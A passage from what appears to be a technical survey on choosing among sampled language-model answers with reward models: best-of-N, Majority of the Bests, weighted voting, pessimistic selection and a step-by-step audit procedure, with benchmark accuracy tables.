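For tasks with a short final answer, one option is Majority of the Bests, described earlier, which runs best-of-N on many small subsets of the answers and returns the most frequent winner. It requires no further generation or scoring. The method draws the subsets with replacement, and their size m must be much smaller than N. With m = N, the top-scoring answer would appear in 63% of the subsets and win each of those, so the result would be the same as best-of-N. Setting m to the square root of N worked nearly as well as the best value Rakhsha and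 colleagues tried.

The earlier benchmark of 27 prompts shows how the rules differ. Between the two halves of the ranking, the success rate rises from 0.1 to 0.5 on 19 prompts and falls from 0.5 to 0.1 on the other 8. The table gives accuracy for very large N when the wrong answers are spread evenly over four different final answers, and when one mistake makes up 60% of them.

| Rule | Wrong answers spread out | One common mistake |
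|---|---|---|
| Random pick | 30% | 30% |
| Best-of-N | 38% | 38% |
| Majority of the Bests | 70% | 70% |
| Majority vote | 100% | 0% |

With these success rates, picking at random instead of using the scores would improve accuracy only if more than half the prompts were inverted. Majority of the Bests is right on all 19 normal prompts, where the correct answer is the most frequent winner, and wrong on all 8 inverted ones. Inversion does not affect a majority vote, but a single common mistake can make the vote wrong on both normal and inverted prompts.

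In real tests with 128 answers per question, Majority of the Bests improved on best-of-N in 25 of 30 combinations of benchmark, generator and reward model. Rakhsha and colleagues also compared Majority of the Bests with weighted voting, which adds up the scores of all answers that share a final answer.

| Rule | MATH500, Llama-3.1-8B with ArmoRM | CommonsenseQA, Qwen2.5-3B with GRM |
|---|---|---|
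| Best-of-N | 51.6% | 77.7% |
| Majority vote | 60.7% | 76.2% |
| Weighted vote | 62.9% | 54.9% |
| Majority of the Bests | 62.9% | 77.4% |

The gain was largest on questions where the correct answer won more often than any other but far from always. Majority of the Bests can do worse than best-of-N when the reward model is accurate and correct answers are rare, because a small subset may not contain a correct one.

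Weighted voting depends on the size of the scores as well as their order. If the scores are negative, each extra vote counts against an answer, which may be why weighted voting did so badly on CommonsenseQA. *Optimal Aggregation of LLM and PRM Signals for Efficient Test-Time Scaling* (2025) used correctness labels to work out the best weights for six pairs of generator and process model. The weights differed between pairs, so using one pair's weights for another could reduce accuracy. Low scores consistently received negative weights, so repeating a low-scoring answer reduced its chance of winning.

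Voting is harder to apply to code because two correct programs rarely have the same text. A system would first have to group programs by their behaviour, as GenCluster does.

### Spreading checks beyond the top ranks

Another safeguard for a system with a checker is to check some low-scoring answers too. For the same 27 prompts, the next table shows how often k checks find a correct answer if each prompt has a large pool of answers.

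| Answers checked | k = 2 | k = 4 | k = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All from the higher-scoring half | 58% | 76% | 87% |
| Equal numbers from each half | 55% | 80% | 96% |
| Chosen at random | 51% | 76% | 94% |

With two checks, using both on higher-scoring answers works best. With four or more, spreading them across the higher- and lower-scoring halves works better, because another check in the higher-scoring half adds little on a normal prompt and rarely finds a correct answer on an inverted one.

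A system that keeps searching until an answer passes can hedge in a similar way by dividing its effort equally between ADAP and checking new answers as they arrive. The total effort is then at most about twice that of whichever method would have finished first. Dughmi and colleagues' method for other sets of possible functions h has a stricter fallback. When the centered star number is larger than v/g, the effort of a check relative to a draw, the method checks every answer without using the scores.

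### What recalibration can change

Recalibration isn't one of these remedies, because a strictly increasing map leaves the ranking unchanged and isotonic regression can only merge neighbouring groups into ties. Reversing part of the ranking could put a lower-scoring group on top, but the new order might be wrong on a new prompt.

In the earlier failing example, with success rates of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3, merging the upper two levels raises best-of-N accuracy at large N from 30% to 45%, and swapping them raises it to 60%. If the rates on another prompt are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, the original order gives 60%, merging still gives 45%, and swapping gives 30%. Swapping therefore helps only if the pattern in the labels carries over to new prompts. PPE gives reason to doubt that it will, since all six reward models that failed at the top did so with only some generators.

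Recalibration helps rules that use the size of a score. Iyengar compared wrong MATH-500 answers from two Llama-3.1 generators. At a fixed score threshold, 16 of 19 reward models accepted more wrong answers from the 70-billion-parameter generator than from the 8-billion-parameter one. After Iyengar adjusted the threshold for each generator so that 90% of its correct answers passed, that number fell to 9.

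### Regularized and pessimistic best-of-N

In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (2026) also merge the top of the ranking into one large tie. Their method draws N answers and returns a random one from the top N/M. As N grows, accuracy settles at the average success rate in the top 1/M of the ranking, so faults in a much smaller group at the very top do little harm. They prove that the method's shortfall against a better generator has an upper limit that doesn't increase with N.

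This limit is of little use when answers are simply right or wrong. It includes M times the rate at which the reward model disagrees with the truth on pairs of answers. Ranking one correct answer above another counts as half a disagreement, so even a perfect reward model has a rate of at least 0.25 if it never gives ties. When M is 4 or more, the limit is too loose to exclude any result. Someone also has to choose M, and Sriraman and Block show that ordinary best-of-N with a well-chosen N is already close to optimal by their measure.

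Pessimistic methods instead lower the scores of answers that the reward model may be judging badly. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) train a small network to predict the reward model's internal activations on typical answers. A large prediction error suggests an unusual answer, so they subtract a multiple of the error from the answer's score. Unlike recalibration, this can change the ranking without correctness labels. At N = 512, it raised accuracy from 71.5% to 81.1% on GSM8K and from 1.7% to 11.0% on BigBench-Hard, a set of varied reasoning tasks. Choosing the answer with the smallest prediction error and ignoring the reward model's score gave 80.3% and 22.1%, so most of the benefit came from avoiding unusual answers. Yu and colleagues prove an advantage over best-of-N only in a simplified setting where the true reward is a linear function.

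A selection rule can also be too pessimistic. *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* (2026) constructs a case in which the most cautious estimate scores every candidate zero, so it can't identify a good one. *Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) adjusts how cautious it is on each prompt according to how heavy the upper tail of the prompt's scores is. We can't tell from the shape of that tail whether the answers in it are correct, so this method also needs testing on labelled data.

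### An audit procedure

Iyengar compared ways of dividing compute among generators, samples and checks, and every fixed rule lost at least 2.5 percentage points in some setting. Choosing with a small labelled sample came within 0.8 points of the best choice in hindsight. The best reward signal on one benchmark can be a poor one on another. A score that combined many judges and reward models selected correct answers 86% to 93% of the time on MATH-500 but only about 43% of the time on GPQA, less than a single call to a language-model judge. An audit therefore has to use the system's own generator and reward model, on the kind of problem the system will be used for.

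1. **Fix the system.** Write down the generator, sampling settings, reward model, input format and any rule for combining step scores. Decide the largest N and the number of checks the system can afford.
2. **Collect labelled pools.** Sample several times that N for each prompt, score and label every answer, and relabel a random sample carefully. Split the prompts into two halves at random before looking at any results.
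3. **Test the first half.** Plot the rank curve, coverage and best-of-N accuracy, then calculate each prompt's AUC with its uncertainty. Run the same tests on a deliberately poor score, such as answer length. Gui and colleagues did this on PPE, and the top-scoring answers were worse than average on all five benchmarks. If the tests can't expose a score known to be bad, the pool is probably too small.
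4. **Inspect the top ranks.** Compare the success rate in the top 1% and 5% with the rate just below, and read some of the high-scoring wrong answers. In PPE's six failures, these were polished programs, about 13% longer than other wrong ones and more likely to include documentation.
5. **Choose a rule on the first half.** Compare best-of-N at several values of N with softened selection, voting and a random pick, at equal compute. The best rule can change with the budget. On SWE-bench Verified, rejecting patches that scored below 0.5 cut the success rate from 32.5% to 25.1% when there was only one attempt, because nothing replaced the correct patches it rejected. Stricter thresholds became worthwhile from about four attempts.
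6. **Confirm it on the second half.** Compare the chosen rule with plain best-of-N on the same prompts, and resample whole prompts to get an interval for the difference. Comparing accuracy between the halves would be misleading, since in Iyengar's coding data they differed by up to 3 to 8 points in difficulty alone. If the interval includes zero, the data give no clear reason to prefer the more complicated rule.
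7. **Repeat after any change** to the generator, the reward model or the other settings from the first step.
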